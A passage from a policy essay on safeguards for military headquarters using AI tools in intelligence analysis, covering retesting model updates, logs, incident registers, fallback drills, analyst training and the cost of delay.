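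The second test takes much less work than the first because software can compare the two models' answers, and people need to read only those that changed. If 40 answers changed and each takes three minutes to read, the review takes two hours, which a unit can spare even under the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models. The test is useful only if the unit has the right to refuse the update.

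### Logs, incident reports and working without the tool

The log for each summary should record the model and version, the instruction, the items the software retrieved, the draft, the analyst's changes, and who approved it. Investigators can then work out whether an error came from the search, the model or the reviewer. With a log like this, the Americans could find out within minutes which chatbot misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo.

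Logs create a security risk because they collect many secrets in one place. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a model built from classified data may need a higher classification than any single item in the data, and the same reasoning applies to a log. Auditors need access to the log, but most users don't.

Sharing incident reports helps units notice problems that each might mistake for bad luck. Suppose 40 headquarters use the same tool, and each finds one case a month in which it dropped a hedge. No single headquarters would have much reason to worry. But a shared register would receive 40 reports a month, and somebody could notice that 30 of them involved the same version of the model. The register should include near misses, which analysts will report only if they don't expect to be punished.

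Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told the GAO that, during the working council's break, they had run into problems that more collaboration could have helped with, according to Military Times.

Units also need a way to reach the vendor. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes Pentagon contract terms from October 2026 that can require vendors to accept reports of faulty outputs and respond to written notices within 15 business days. The terms are mainly about political bias, but they also call for "truth-seeking", which includes factual accuracy, so a fabricated source ought to qualify as a faulty output. That response time may be fast enough to fix a product, but when a tanker has to turn within 24 hours, the headquarters needs someone on duty who can stop using the tool and warn other units.

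It also needs a plan for working without the tool. If the translation system failed during the tanker decision, the one analyst who reads the local language could get through 96 of the 400 foreign items in an eight-hour shift. A good plan would put the port authority's notices first and rumours last, and include phone numbers for the harbour master and the ally. The UK Ministry of Defence wants training to include difficult cases in which staff have to fall back on other ways of working.

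A unit that practises working without an AI tool will also find it easier to switch off a bad one. Britain requires staff to take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, but a headquarters that can no longer handle its incoming messages without the system will be tempted to interpret those bounds more loosely.

### Training analysts

A supervisor can turn the three abilities in Vogel and colleagues' 2021 proposal (using a system's output, knowing its limits and finding other sources) into exercises on old cases:

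- Give analysts a summary with links to its sources, and ask what they would tell the commander.
- Before running the tool on 20 debriefs, ask them to predict which ones it will get wrong.
- Remove the inspection notice from the pile, and see whether anyone thinks of calling the port.

Commanders need training too, because they set the deadlines and decide what to delegate. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that the force has to become "AI literate", since the people doing the fighting will decide when to deploy these systems.

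A short introduction to AI may do more harm than good. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with a little background in AI changed their answers after its advice more often than people with the least. Outlook India reports that several sources told CNN younger analysts are more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it gives some reason to doubt that being comfortable with chatbots makes people careful with them.

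Reading a list of principles probably isn't enough to change how analysts make ethical decisions. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study by McNamara and colleagues in which software engineering students and professional developers answered survey questions about ethical decisions. Reading a code of ethics beforehand made no statistically significant difference to their answers. The participants weren't intelligence analysts, but analysts are unlikely to be much more easily influenced by reading a code.

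A headquarters could test whether its course works by training a randomly chosen half of its analysts in March and the other half in April, and giving everyone the same practice summaries in between. If the trained group doesn't catch more planted errors or find more missing notices, the course needs changing. With only four analysts, the result would be mostly noise, so small units should pool their results.

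### Can an army afford the delay?

The main objection to these safeguards is that they take time, and an opponent may not wait. Hegseth said the department now regards barriers in testing and contracting as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The objection has some merit, because if the headquarters spends six months approving a translation tool, analysts will leave port notices unread during that time, and one of those notices could save a convoy.

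Much of the time lost to testing is lost before a crisis, and the loss is often small. Suppose a new model would save four more minutes per report than the current one, and a headquarters writes 40 reports a week. If testing takes two weeks, the headquarters would miss about five hours of savings. The loss is greater if the unit has no tool at all, and the commander could then allow machine translation immediately for finding leads while testing continues.

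Whether checks take too long during an operation depends on the task. For personnel files and routine berth notices, they mostly do, and checking a sample is enough. The tanker's commander has time for the release checks, which take about three and a quarter of the 24 hours available. Sending the aircraft after the Chinese ship quickly gained very little, since the Americans could probably have followed the ship while somebody opened the manifest. When software detects an intruder on a supply network, staff can let it disconnect one server at once and check afterwards, because they can reconnect the server if the software was wrong.

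The objection is strongest when a mistake would be permanent and there are only minutes to act, as with a possible missile launch. But nobody can review the output in that time, so the need for speed is a reason to test more beforehand.

An opponent that skips these safeguards will sometimes act first and be right, but it will also act on more false reports and be easier to fool with planted ones. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Daniels argues that responsible AI should mean the same thing as operationally effective AI. This is plausible for testing, but less so for all the paperwork and committee reviews.

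If a unit can't put every safeguard in place, it should give priority to those with evidence behind them. Experiments support having analysts form their own view on serious questions before they see the AI's answer. Good practical evidence supports testing under local conditions, since Project Maven's algorithms worked in deserts but did badly in the Philippines. The case for retesting after updates and checking random samples rests mostly on simple arithmetic.

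Support for logs, incident registers, outside audits and fallback drills comes mainly from argument and from experience in other fields, such as aviation. They're still worth having, especially logs, which take little effort once the software keeps them automatically. The idea that lists of principles change what people do has the least support. A headquarters with one free afternoon should use it to test the tool on 20 old port notices, and can send the principles by email.
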